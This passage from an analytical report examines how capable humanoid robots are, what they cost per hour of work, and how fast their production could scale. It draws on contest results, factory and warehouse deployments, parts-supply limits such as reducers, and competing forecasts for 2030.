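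Research benchmarks measure how much of a set of tasks a robot can complete, a figure that is hard to find for the Games. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, software controlled a two-armed robot on wheels through 50 household tasks in a detailed simulation. Teams could train their software on 200 human demonstrations of each task. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry, which scored 26 per cent. The scoring gives credit for partly finished tasks, so the robot completed at most 26 per cent of its attempts, and probably fewer. The result is about a year old, and newer models may well do better. But the software had seen people do each task many times, so the result is hardly a test of unfamiliar work.

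Sharing data between robots could help. Fung describes Open X-Embodiment, a project that has pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot. A robot can learn from another's data what a shirt looks like or where its shoulders are. But it can't simply copy the other robot's movements, because its hands, joints and cameras differ, and a humanoid must keep its balance as it reaches across a table. Robot skills therefore spread more slowly than software.

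Galbot's founder, Wang He, is more optimistic. He accepts that collecting data for unfamiliar settings is still a bottleneck and may not be worth the cost, but he expects the cost of training for each new task to fall quickly as models generalise better. *赛场照见人形机器人新跨越* (Sun and Hua, 2026) gives no figures for this training cost, which is crucial to how quickly robots can take over physical work. If every new task needs thousands of hours of data, robots will take over one task at a time, much as in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario. If a few demonstrations are enough, one improvement in the model could let robots take on hundreds of tasks at once.

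Wang Xingxing defines the breakthrough as a robot that can enter an unfamiliar place and complete about 80 per cent of everyday tasks from simple spoken or written instructions. He thinks this could happen within two to three years, and within ten at the latest. The Bayesian Investor post predicts that robots will do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, which falls within Wang's range of 2028 to 2036. But Wang's standard is lower, since few employers would keep a worker who failed at one in five everyday tasks.

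### What a medal is worth to an employer

A successful run at the Games shows that a robot can do the task in front of judges and under the same rules as its competitors, which is better evidence than a company's own video. It doesn't show whether the work would be profitable. Liu Weiliang, a Beijing official who helped plan the Games, therefore went too far in telling Xinhua that performance in the contests "provides evidence of commercial viability".

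Suppose a restaurant robot costs $5 an hour to own and run and takes 6 minutes 55 seconds per order, as Galbot's winner did. Each order then costs 58 cents. When the robot fails, a worker paid $20 an hour spends six minutes fixing the problem, which costs $2. The same worker could complete the order by hand in two minutes, for 67 cents.

| Share of orders that fail | Average cost per order with the robot |
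|---|---|
| 2% | $0.62 |
| 5% | $0.68 |
| 20% | $0.98 |

The robot saves money at a failure rate of 2 per cent but not at 5 per cent. At 20 per cent, which matches Wang Xingxing's definition of a breakthrough, it costs almost 50 per cent more than the person. The wages and prices are invented, and a robot that could work through the night might be worth a higher price. But the example shows why a restaurant owner would learn more from a failure rate over thousands of orders than from the winning time. Breakdowns and wear, which a half-hour contest can't measure, would also matter.

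Teams also prepare for particular contests. One company told Yang that it used the same robot hardware in the restaurant and emergency events but adapted the software to each event's rules. The organisers limited the value of such preparation by varying the shop orders, the empty shelf spaces and the position of misplaced goods. A medal therefore shows some ability to adapt, but mostly within a task the team knew about in advance.

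Contests can also make robots look less useful than they are, because an employer can arrange the workplace around the machine. A restaurant could fix the tongs to the robot's hand, choose a microwave that takes commands by radio and buy a drinks machine that stops by itself at 200 millilitres. A library can map its rooms once and keep the shelves where they are. Each change removes a step at which robots failed in Beijing, so a robot may be worth its cost in a prepared workplace well before it could win a contest.

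## How humanoid robots perform in paid work

Most of the humanoids sold so far probably do no productive work. Alex Zhou, whose company LinkerBot makes robot hands, told Bloomberg in October that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working. He said most of the rest had gone into entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment blog post, relays his estimate along with one from Helen Fang of HSBC. She estimates that factories account for half of demand, government and private programmes for 30 per cent, and exhibitions and demonstrations for 20 per cent. Both estimates could be right, since a factory may buy a robot only to test it.

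Sales figures alone don't establish how well humanoid robots perform in paid work. The Chinese maker AgiBot had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan (somewhat under $300 million) in the first half of 2026, according to *机器人也有“考核标准”了 智元发布首个“工时KPI”Worken* (温, 2026), a report from a company event. Agility Robotics, the US maker of the humanoid Digit, had revenue of $174,362 in the same six months. But AgiBot's total presumably includes robots sold for any purpose, and Agility sold no robots in that period.

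At the same event, AgiBot's co-founder Peng Zhihui proposed a better measure, which he calls Worken:

productive hours = active robots × hours of autonomous work × relative output.

Under this formula, showroom robots and teleoperated robots both score zero. The formula still needs an agreed baseline for output, and companies rarely publish all three numbers it requires.

A robot deployment described as "commercial" can still be a test, since customers can pay for robots while testing them. When Agility announced its plan to list on the stock market, it advertised "proven, active commercial deployments", while The Robot Report described its Digit robot as being in commercial trials.

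### Sheet metal, totes and tablets

Three deployments have at least some published numbers. Most come from the robot makers.

| | Figure 02 at BMW | Digit at GXO | AgiBot at Longcheer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Loading sheet metal for welding | Moving plastic totes to a conveyor | Loading, unloading and moving parts on a tablet line |
| Robots | Probably one at a time | 3 | 8 |
| Robot-hours | 1,250 | Not given for this site | At most 1,152 |
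| Output | Over 90,000 parts | Over 100,000 totes | Not given |
| Accuracy | Target above 99% | 98% "while on-task" | 100% at telling good products from faulty ones |
| Human intervention | Target of zero per shift | Not given | Not given |

The US company Figure ran its robot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. In each cycle it had to place three metal parts on a fixture, to within 5 millimetres, before conventional robot arms welded them. BMW required a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. At that rate, 1,250 hours of work is 125 shifts, or about six months for one robot.

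The totals also give a rough estimate of speed. At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, so the robot averaged one cycle every 150 seconds, or 56 per cent of the required pace. The hours could include waiting for parts or for the line. If so, the robot may have kept up whenever it had work, but much of its time went unused. By Peng's formula, with BMW's required pace as the baseline, the whole deployment amounts to about 700 productive hours, or four months of full-time work by one person.

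Torka, writing for BMW in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, confirms the main claim that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 X3 cars over ten months, and quotes a BMW manager who calls the project a pilot. Figure has since brought its next model to the plant to pick parts out of unsorted containers and put them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. That job is harder because the parts arrive at varying angles. But Figure calls it a "first demonstration" in *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) and gives no results.

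Digit has the longest record with a paying customer. GXO, a US logistics company, uses it at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, to lift totes off small mobile robots and put them on a conveyor. GXO itself confirms that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). That averages about 165 totes per working day over the 28 months from the contract in June 2024 to GXO's statement in October 2026. A person moving one tote every 30 seconds would move that many in under an hour and a half. The true rate could be well above this if the robots passed 100,000 long before October, but neither GXO nor Agility, Digit's maker, has published totes per hour.

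AgiBot's test was the shortest and the most intensive. Eight robots worked around the clock on a tablet line at Longcheer Technology in Nanchang from 23 to 28 June, which gave almost as many robot-hours as Figure's six months. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports the results, all of which come from interviews with AgiBot executives, and describes the run as a "prototype validation". Six days is too short to show how quickly hands and joints wear out. At BMW, the forearm was the part of Figure's robot that failed most often.

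### A hundred steps and four hundred cycles

At the same success rate per step, longer jobs fail much more often than the earlier 20-step example. If the robot can't retry failed steps, it completes a 100-step job 37 per cent of the time at 99 per cent per step, and 90 per cent of the time at 99.9 per cent. To finish 99 out of 100 such jobs, it would need 99.99 per cent per step.

Today's paid jobs have few steps, but the robot repeats them all day. A ten-hour shift at BMW's required pace has about 428 cycles.

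| Success per cycle | Average failures per shift | Shifts without any failure |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 8.6 | 0.02% |
| 99% | 4.3 | 1.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 65% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 96% |

Figure aimed for more than 99 per cent accuracy and no human intervention during a shift. A robot that barely met the accuracy target would misload about four parts a shift, so it would have to fix nearly all of its own mistakes to meet the intervention target.

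How much a failure matters depends on what is waiting for the robot. If a worker needs five minutes to fix each failure, a robot with 98 per cent accuracy takes up 43 minutes of that worker's shift. This is tolerable in a warehouse where a dropped tote holds up nothing else. On a line that needs new parts every 84 seconds, a five-minute stop delays three or four cars. Digit's 98 per cent may therefore be good enough for GXO but far too low for a carmaker. The figure also covers only performance "while on-task", which excludes any time the robot spends stopped or charging.

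Robots already do better at some narrow jobs. Nexithon Technologies reports that PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial, and cut the cycle time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. Zero errors in 2,283 tasks gives 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate was below about 0.13 per cent under the trial's conditions, but a new batch of parts or a worn gripper could change that rate.

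### What an hour of robot work costs

A robot's hourly cost is easier to compare with a wage if it covers as much output as a worker produces in an hour:

cost = (price/(life × hours per year) + upkeep per hour + supervision × wage)/speed.

Supervision is the share of one person's time that each robot needs, and speed is the robot's output per hour relative to a worker's. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, lasts five years and works 4,000 hours a year at half a worker's speed. Upkeep costs a tenth of the purchase price each year, and one person earning $30 an hour supervises five robots. Each hour of robot time then costs $5 for the purchase, $2.50 for upkeep and $6 for supervision, or $13.50 in total. Because the robot takes two hours to do what a worker does in one, that work costs $27, compared with $30 for a worker.

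The next table changes one assumption at a time. "Twice as good" means double the speed, half the price, and so on.

| Assumption | Starting value | Cost if half as good | Cost if twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Half a worker's | $54 | $13.50 |
| Price | $100,000 | $42 | $19.50 |
| Hours of use | 4,000 a year | $42 | $19.50 |
| Supervision | One person per five robots | $39 | $21 |
| Working life | Five years | $37 | $22 |

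A change in speed affects cost more than an equal change in any other factor, because every other cost is divided by speed. In practice, though, supervision varies the most. If every robot needs its own operator, the cost rises to $75, and $60 of that would remain even if the robot were free. If robots need no supervision, the cost falls to $15. Better AI can increase speed and reduce supervision, so it is worth more to a buyer than a cheaper motor. This supports the view that machine intelligence will soon raise physical output, provided it works on real parts in real factories.

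Price is still a serious obstacle, though estimates vary. McKinsey's article *Humanoid robots* puts the cost of today's prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000, well above Forethought's range of $30,000 to $150,000. With the other assumptions unchanged, McKinsey's range gives an hourly cost of $34.50 to $87. McKinsey thinks the cost of a robot must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for humanoids to compete widely with human labour, which would give $15 to $19.50 an hour. Unitree already sells humanoids for less than $10,000, but McKinsey says they can carry almost nothing.

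Battery life limits how long humanoids can work. Most run for two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey, so 4,000 hours a year would require quick battery swaps or spare robots. At a car-parts factory owned by the German company Schaeffler, Digit has worked two four-hour shifts a day with a break to recharge. Over 250 days that is 2,000 hours, which raises the cost in the example to $42. Longer hours also lower the cost less than the table shows if robots wear out with use rather than with age.

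Agility's plans imply a higher price than the example. Its managers described a robot that brings in about $500,000 over five years, or $100,000 a year. At that price, a customer that pays workers $30 an hour would save money only if each robot replaced more than 3,300 hours of labour a year, about 1.7 full-time jobs. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company has made no return on its humanoids yet but expects one in a couple of years, according to a *Forbes* report that Nexithon Technologies cites.

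Agility's current customers seem to pay much less than the $100,000 a year per robot projected for a newer model. At that price, its revenue for the first half of 2026 would cover only three or four robots. Its slides list three at GXO and eight at Schaeffler, although Schaeffler has said it has three. Some of these robots may be on discounted trials, but the revenue is too small to show that customers will pay the full price. In 2025 Agility made an operating loss of nearly $140 million on revenue of $1.8 million, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026).

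### Working without fences

At Schaeffler, Digit worked behind a plexiglass barrier because it couldn't detect people nearby. Barriers take away much of the advantage of a human shape, because a company that has fenced off an area could often use a cheaper fixed arm there.

Existing safety rules don't fit humanoid robots well. The international standard ISO 10218 and its companion ISO/TS 15066 mainly cover robot arms. An arm that shares a space with workers must slow down or stop when somebody comes close, or move so gently that a collision can't injure them. If something goes wrong, an arm can usually cut its power and stay where it is, but a two-legged robot that does so falls over. Digit weighs about 65 kilograms and could injure someone if it fell on them.

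When McKinsey wrote, the standards body was still drafting a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, which will cover falls, predictable behaviour and safe contact with people. To work without fences, McKinsey expects a humanoid to need several layers of protection:

- cameras and sensors that detect people before contact;
- motors that limit how hard the robot can push, and limbs that give way;
- motion planning that reacts in real time, and a way to recover from a fall;
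- tests and certification showing that all of this works.

The requirements affect cost as well as whether a robot is allowed to operate. A robot that slows down whenever someone walks past produces less, and the hourly calculation depends more on speed than on any other assumption. In a busy aisle, more cautious software could make a robot safer but also unprofitable.

Agility says its next model, Digit 5, will be able to work around people. In the headline of *Agility Launches Digit 5*, Koetsier (2026) announced the end of safety cages. But the claim has not yet been tested in an ordinary warehouse. Agility has built only about ten of these robots and plans to let selected customers use them in the first half of 2027.

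### How buyers limit their risk

GXO's latest agreement shows how a large customer deals with these uncertainties. In November it announced a plan for up to 1,000 Apollo robots from the US company Apptronik over four years, but the commitment is much smaller. Trials in working warehouses begin in 2027, and the two companies will judge each use against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). They intend to expand beyond the trials only if the robots meet these targets, and would start in North America in late 2027.

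GXO would also rent the robots as a service instead of buying them, which leaves more of the risk of breakdowns and outdated hardware with the maker. It has similar agreements with Agility and a third company, Reflex Robotics. At $100,000 per robot a year, 1,000 robots would cost GXO $100 million annually, while a one-year trial with 20 would risk $2 million if it failed.

This caution slows deployment. GXO first tested Digit in late 2023 and signed a contract in June 2024. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that its next two Digit sites are due to open in early 2027, more than three years after the first test. In Leipzig, BMW Group put another humanoid, Hexagon's AEON, through a theoretical evaluation and laboratory tests, then a first trial in the plant in December 2025. It planned a second trial for April 2026, before the start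 of the pilot that summer.

Agility's largest order is also weaker evidence of demand than it appears. The company advertises more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, but this is one three-year contract for 1,000 robots with a customer that has ties to Agility. The contract depends on the robots meeting milestones and specifications. As the customer deploys the robots, it also receives warrants (rights to buy Agility shares at a set price), so it may want the robots partly to get the shares.

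These delays support the view that organisations determine how quickly robots are adopted, but they also occur because the robots don't yet pay for themselves. A company that could save $15 an hour on every robot would have much less reason to wait three years before opening a second site. Zhan Kun, AgiBot's senior vice-president for supply chain, told China Daily that the difficulty of finding commercially viable uses now limits large-scale adoption more than manufacturing capacity does.

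### Whether working robots produce better robots

Each working robot also records what it sees and does. Developers can use those recordings to train better software, which makes robots worth using in more places, where they record more data. If this feedback loop is strong, a few thousand unprofitable robots today could lead to very capable ones later.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model such a loop for the whole economy. A machine's productivity at a task is

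f × D^η,

where D is the data available for the task, f reflects how easily a machine learns from it, and η, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly extra data loses its value. With η at 0.5, doubling productivity takes four times the data. With η at 0.25, it takes 16 times.

Suppose first that data from one task is useless for every other. Automation then eventually reaches all tasks if the elasticity of substitution between them is no higher than 1/η, because buyers can't do without the tasks machines do badly. People keep doing those tasks, and their work generates the data that later trains machines. If substitution is easier than that, automation can stall. For example, a warehouse might put everything in boxes, which robots handle well, and stop using soft bags. Robots would then keep improving at boxes but never collect enough data to handle bags.

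Since η is below 1, 1/η is above 1. Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 easily meets the condition, so in this model their weak links guarantee full automation eventually, though it can take a very long time. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks left to people falls ever more slowly. If it halved between year 5 and year 10, the next halvings might come in years 20 and 40. When firms can also build more machines, the model produces explosive growth.

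Automation is less likely to stall when data from one task helps with others. Recordings of a robot moving totes might help train robots to stack boxes, and recordings of stacking might help train them to load lorries. Farboodi and colleagues find that if such chains link all tasks, automation eventually reaches all of them, whatever the elasticity. Progress can still be very uneven, because a core of closely related tasks may improve quickly on its own data while little of that data reaches the rest of the economy.

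The model probably overestimates robots in two ways. First, it counts every completed task as data, even when a person did the work. A robot learns less from video of a packer's hands than from its own attempts, because the video doesn't record how hard the packer grips. Second, it leaves out the "cold start", in which a machine can't do a task at all until it has enough data. Farboodi and colleagues discuss a version that includes this. In that version, with η at 0.5, doubling the difficulty of getting started quadruples the data required. This could be the main obstacle for robots, since nobody will pay for one that can't yet do the job.

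In the model, data also keeps its value forever. Figure retired the robots it had used at BMW, and their successors have touch sensors in the hands, cameras in the palms and redesigned wrists. Recordings from the old robots can still show where a part belongs, but not what the new touch sensors should detect when a robot handles it.

The amount of data could still grow very fast. Agility says its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in total, according to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI*. A thousand robots working 4,000 hours each would add about 60 times as much in one year. That would make the robots roughly eight times as productive if η were 0.5, but only about 50 per cent more productive if it were 0.1. Variety matters too, because another thousand hours of lifting the same totes adds little new information.

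AgiBot's account of the tablet line gives slight evidence of faster learning. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later copies, which did the same job, took one to two weeks. Setting up an unfamiliar job in two weeks, on a different product in a different factory, would be much stronger evidence that data from one task helps with the next.

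## How fast robot production can grow

If a robot could do most manual jobs cheaply, buyers would want far more of them than factories now make. Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly production could catch up. They compare current growth with how past industries responded to sudden demand, then check whether factories or parts would run short. They assume ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They leave out robots that build robots, which would speed up production only once many capable machines were at work.

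### Output in 2025

The doubling times below come from the trend between 2022 and 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 29% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 22% |

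The humanoid trend is the least reliable because it starts from a very small base. Charles Moon of Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, told Daily Maverick that most humanoids made in 2024 were prototypes and that his firm regards 2025 as the first year of mass production. Demand could also collapse, since few of the robots do productive work. If the trend continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids in the world by 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this much more speculative than their projections for other robots, though they note that humanoid makers have barely begun to automate their own production lines.

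Four-legged robots are a better guide than robotic arms to what happens when a new kind of robot becomes commercially useful. Companies buy them for inspection and security, and Chinese makers have brought prices more than 90 per cent below those of the US pioneer Boston Dynamics. The cheapest now cost about $1,600. The slow growth of robotic arms may not be permanent either, since China's manufacturing boom restarted growth in the 2010s after a long plateau.

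### How industries responded to sudden demand

To estimate the effect of a surge in demand, Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war suddenly made governments want much more of a complex product. They measured how many times larger output became each year before and after the surge, then divided the second number by the first to get the acceleration.

| Case | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Acceleration |
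|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| Camera-steered drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière base their range of growth multiples for robots, 1.4 to 2.2, on planes, tanks and shells. Synthetic rubber had a much higher multiple because the industry barely existed before the war, so the first few plants multiplied its output. Even so, the US government needed four years to build that industry. Drone makers went from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year, but the worldwide multiple for drones is below the range, probably because other factories were already making many such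 drones for other buyers.

Leaving out these two cases is reasonable for robot arms and robot vacuum cleaners, which established industries make in large numbers. It is less clearly reasonable for humanoids, whose position in 2025 was closer to that of synthetic rubber.

The acceleration multiplies the yearly growth factor. Arm production now grows by a factor of 1.09 a year, so an acceleration of 1.4 would raise that factor to 1.52, and an acceleration of 2.2 would raise it to 2.4. A surge therefore adds between half a doubling and slightly more than one doubling each year, whatever the starting speed. Denain and Rivière conclude that production of mature types of robot could double in 10 to 16 months, and that of four-legged robots in 5 to 8. For arms, though, an acceleration of 1.4 gives a doubling time of nearly 20 months.

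For humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that growth slows until output doubles every nine months, and that factories are making about 200,000 a year when demand surges at the end of 2027. Output would then grow 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year, reaching 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. The top of that range is doubtful because 5.5-fold annual growth is faster than any case in the table, including synthetic rubber, and comes from adding a wartime boost to a trend that was already exceptionally fast.

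Robot production could grow more slowly than wartime production did, because governments at war could order car companies to build tanks, which no robot buyer can do. But the growth could also last longer. Wartime demand ended with the war, and output then fell sharply, whereas a robot that could replace manual workers would give investors a reason to keep building for decades.

### Reducers, the parts closest to running out

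Most robot parts are plentiful. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them. The part closest to running short is the reducer, the precision gearbox between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. With a reduction of 100 to 1, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute, with almost 100 times the force if friction is low.

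Reducers are hard to make because any looseness between the gears causes a larger error further along the limb. If a shoulder has a tenth of a degree of play, a hand 70 centimetres away can drift by more than a millimetre. Manufacturers therefore have to shape the gears to within micrometres, and the gears have to keep that shape under heavy loads. This is still far easier than making computer chips, which requires clean rooms and nanometre precision.

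A humanoid needs three kinds of reducer. For each kind, Denain and Rivière divide the number made each year by the number in one robot, which gives the maximum number of humanoids that could be built in a year.

| Kind of reducer | Typical joints | Made per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and others that bear weight | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
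| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The current supply of reducers is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025. Doubling the output of planetary reducers alone wouldn't raise this limit, because the supply of cycloidal reducers would still limit production to about 500,000. The real limit is lower, since the estimate assumes that humanoid makers get every reducer in the world, leaving none for industrial arms.

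Dexterous hands would lower the ceiling further. The robot in these calculations is fairly basic, with 22 reducers. Denain and Rivière put the current version of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, at about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and say that designs like this could require three or more times as many reducers per robot. If the number tripled to 66 and all the extra ones were strain wave reducers, each robot would need 56 strain wave reducers, and the ceiling would fall to about 214,000 robots a year. If each of the 100 actuators in a pair of hands needed its own strain wave reducer, the ceiling would fall to about 107,000. Finger joints also need much smaller reducers than other joints, which existing factories may not be equipped to make.

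But many jobs don't need such hands. A warehouse robot can lift plastic totes with a simple gripper, and Physical Intelligence has used good software to do precise work with simple grippers. So the ceiling depends partly on how skillfully better AI can use cheap hardware.

Reducer makers can also expand. Their current plans imply at least twice today's output by 2028 and four times by 2030, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surges, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

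At that scale, other parts would run short too. Today's supply of torque sensors, which measure how hard a joint pushes, would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, as would the supply of high-resolution encoders, which measure the joint's angle. The supply of planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, would be enough for 1.5 million, and that of servo motors for about 4.5 million. Making 15 million humanoids a year would take 12 times today's supply of torque sensors, 10 times that of roller screws and 30 times that of reducers. A company that got enough reducers could soon run short of sensors, although public data on these parts is poor, and Denain and Rivière think the true supply is probably larger than their figures.

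### Building the factories

Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production of cars eight months after construction started, including time to set up the machines and train workers. This falls within Denain and Rivière's best case of six to nine months for China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual. Most Western plants need two years or more.

Western companies can save time by converting car plants to make robots instead of building new factories. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Converting plants would help less in China, where building a new one takes about as long.

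Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the factory space needed to make robots on RoboFab, the 70,000-square-foot plant where Agility Robotics makes its Digit robots. Agility aims to make 10,000 a year there. They assume the plant will reach 60 per cent of this target, or 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a car plant. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or around 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

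These numbers are small for the world economy, but they assume a production target is met. Denain and Rivière estimate that RoboFab actually makes 150 to 500 robots a year. Even at 500, ten million robots would need more than 12 times as much floor space. The similarity to car plants supports the calculation better, because car companies do reach that density.

### Estimates for 2030

If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, because factories and parts take time. That would leave about two years of rapid growth before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière estimate the yearly production rates that factories could reach by then.

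| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Ambitious but plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | Above 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Drone production can grow fastest because makers don't need purpose-built factories, as Ukraine's workshops showed. The humanoid estimates are lower than the 10 to 30 million derived from the historical cases, as they should be, because those cases don't reflect a shortage of reducers.

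Forecasters who don't assume a sudden leap in ability expect far fewer humanoids. IDC (2026), a market research firm, forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030, and Fortune (2026) reports that Omdia, another such firm, forecasts more than a million a year by the early 2030s. Today's reducer makers could make almost enough reducers for IDC's forecast. If IDC is right, weak demand will limit humanoid production more than the supply of any part.

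Even the high estimates are small compared with the billions of people who do physical work. If each humanoid did one person's job, adding 10 million in a year would expand that workforce by no more than half a per cent. Humanoids could take most of the 2030s to have a large effect on total output, unless production kept multiplying after 2030 or each robot did the work of several people.

### A billion robots from car plants

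In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd gives a much higher estimate of about a billion robots a year from converted car plants. He thinks production could reach this rate, perhaps in under five years, once robots can replace people in many physical jobs. He presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers who know manufacturing to correct it.

Todd uses weight to estimate how many humanoid robots car plants could make. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If car plants could switch half their capacity to robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds up to a billion.

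He expects demand on that scale because robots would become very cheap. He starts from a price of $100,000 and output of perhaps 10,000 a year, and assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent whenever production doubles. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the cost would fall to

$100,000 × 0.8^10 ≈ $10,700.

That rate halves the cost every 3.1 doublings, which is near the middle of the range Forethought uses for robots. But small changes in the rate change the final cost a lot over ten doublings. Todd found estimates from 5 to 40 per cent for other industries, which would give final costs of about $60,000 and $600 respectively.

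A humanoid also contains about a tenth as much material as a car. Todd therefore thinks the cost could eventually fall to $1,000, or $2,000 if the parts for fine movement stay expensive. Extending his cost curve to a billion robots a year would give a similar figure, about $2,500.

A $10,000 robot that worked day and night for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance would roughly double that, and electricity would add 3 cents. Todd put the cost of running the AI at up to $10 an hour, based on the price of a model that is now long out of date, but expected it to become negligible within six years. The total would then be less than $1 an hour, provided the robot could work without supervision. In the earlier example of hourly costs, cutting the robot's price from $100,000 to $10,000 and changing nothing else would still leave a cost of $13.50 for each hour's worth of human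 work, because the robot would still be slow and need a supervisor.

Todd's estimate of a billion is 100 to 200 times Denain and Rivière's plausible range for humanoids in 2030, partly because Todd allows five years instead of three. If humanoid output grew from 200,000 by a factor of 3.5 to 5.5 each year, it would reach between 110 million and a billion after five years. Todd's estimate is therefore at the very top of the historical range, and reaching it would require growth faster than in any of the wartime cases to continue for five years.

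The estimates differ more on how many robots a car plant could make. Todd compares by weight and gets about nine robots for each car no longer built. Denain and Rivière's figures for floor space give slightly less than one. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year. Floor space is probably the better guide, because assembly time depends more on the number of parts and adjustments than on weight. A press can stamp a heavy car door in seconds, while a light robot hand has dozens of small parts. Better designs might let plants make more humanoids in the same floor space, but Todd's estimate requires about ten times as many.

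The estimates differ most in how they treat precision parts. Building a billion humanoids a year with six planetary reducers each would take 6 billion reducers a year, or 2,000 times current output. Reducer makers would have to multiply production by about 4.6 every year for five years, which is nearly the pace of wartime synthetic rubber, and for longer. Todd mentions that some other input, such as a type of sensor, might become the bottleneck, but he doesn't include one in the calculation. Car plants can't make up the shortfall in reducers by themselves, since most of their presses and welding lines can't cut precision gears.

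One reader told Todd that the flow of materials and parts limits production much more often than the factories themselves do. The reader also thought that precise, many-jointed machines still have to be built by hand, and that humanoids would take 20 years to go from the laboratory to mass production. The point about suppliers fits the reducer figures well. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot alone had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, so the 20-year estimate looks far too pessimistic.

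Todd also considers growth without car plants. If production doubled every year, as Tesla's car output did in many years, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years. He guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as past ones, which would shorten the 17 years to between 2 and 9. Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out such help. AI could make a great difference by designing good joints that needed no precision reducers, but if it only managed construction better, growth would still be limited by the wait for gear-cutting machines.

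Denain and Rivière's estimates are the more convincing for the first three years after a surge, because they account for the parts that robots need. Production of a billion robots a year within five years can't be ruled out, but it would require denser factories, either a 2,000-fold rise in reducer output or a way to build robots without them, and uninterrupted growth at a record rate.

### Shipments in 2026

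The surge in demand that these estimates assume has not happened, so data from 2026 can test only their starting points. Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), a news agency report on Counterpoint's latest count. More than 16,000 of those shipped in the third quarter, matching the total for all of 2025. These figures agree with the first-half total of more than 22,000 in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026).

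Other counts of first-half shipments differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. IDC's figure is nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The research firms agree more closely on growth. Shipments were 3.7 times as high as a year earlier by Smart Analytics Global's count, about 4 times by Counterpoint's and 5.3 times by IDC's, so they doubled every five to six months.

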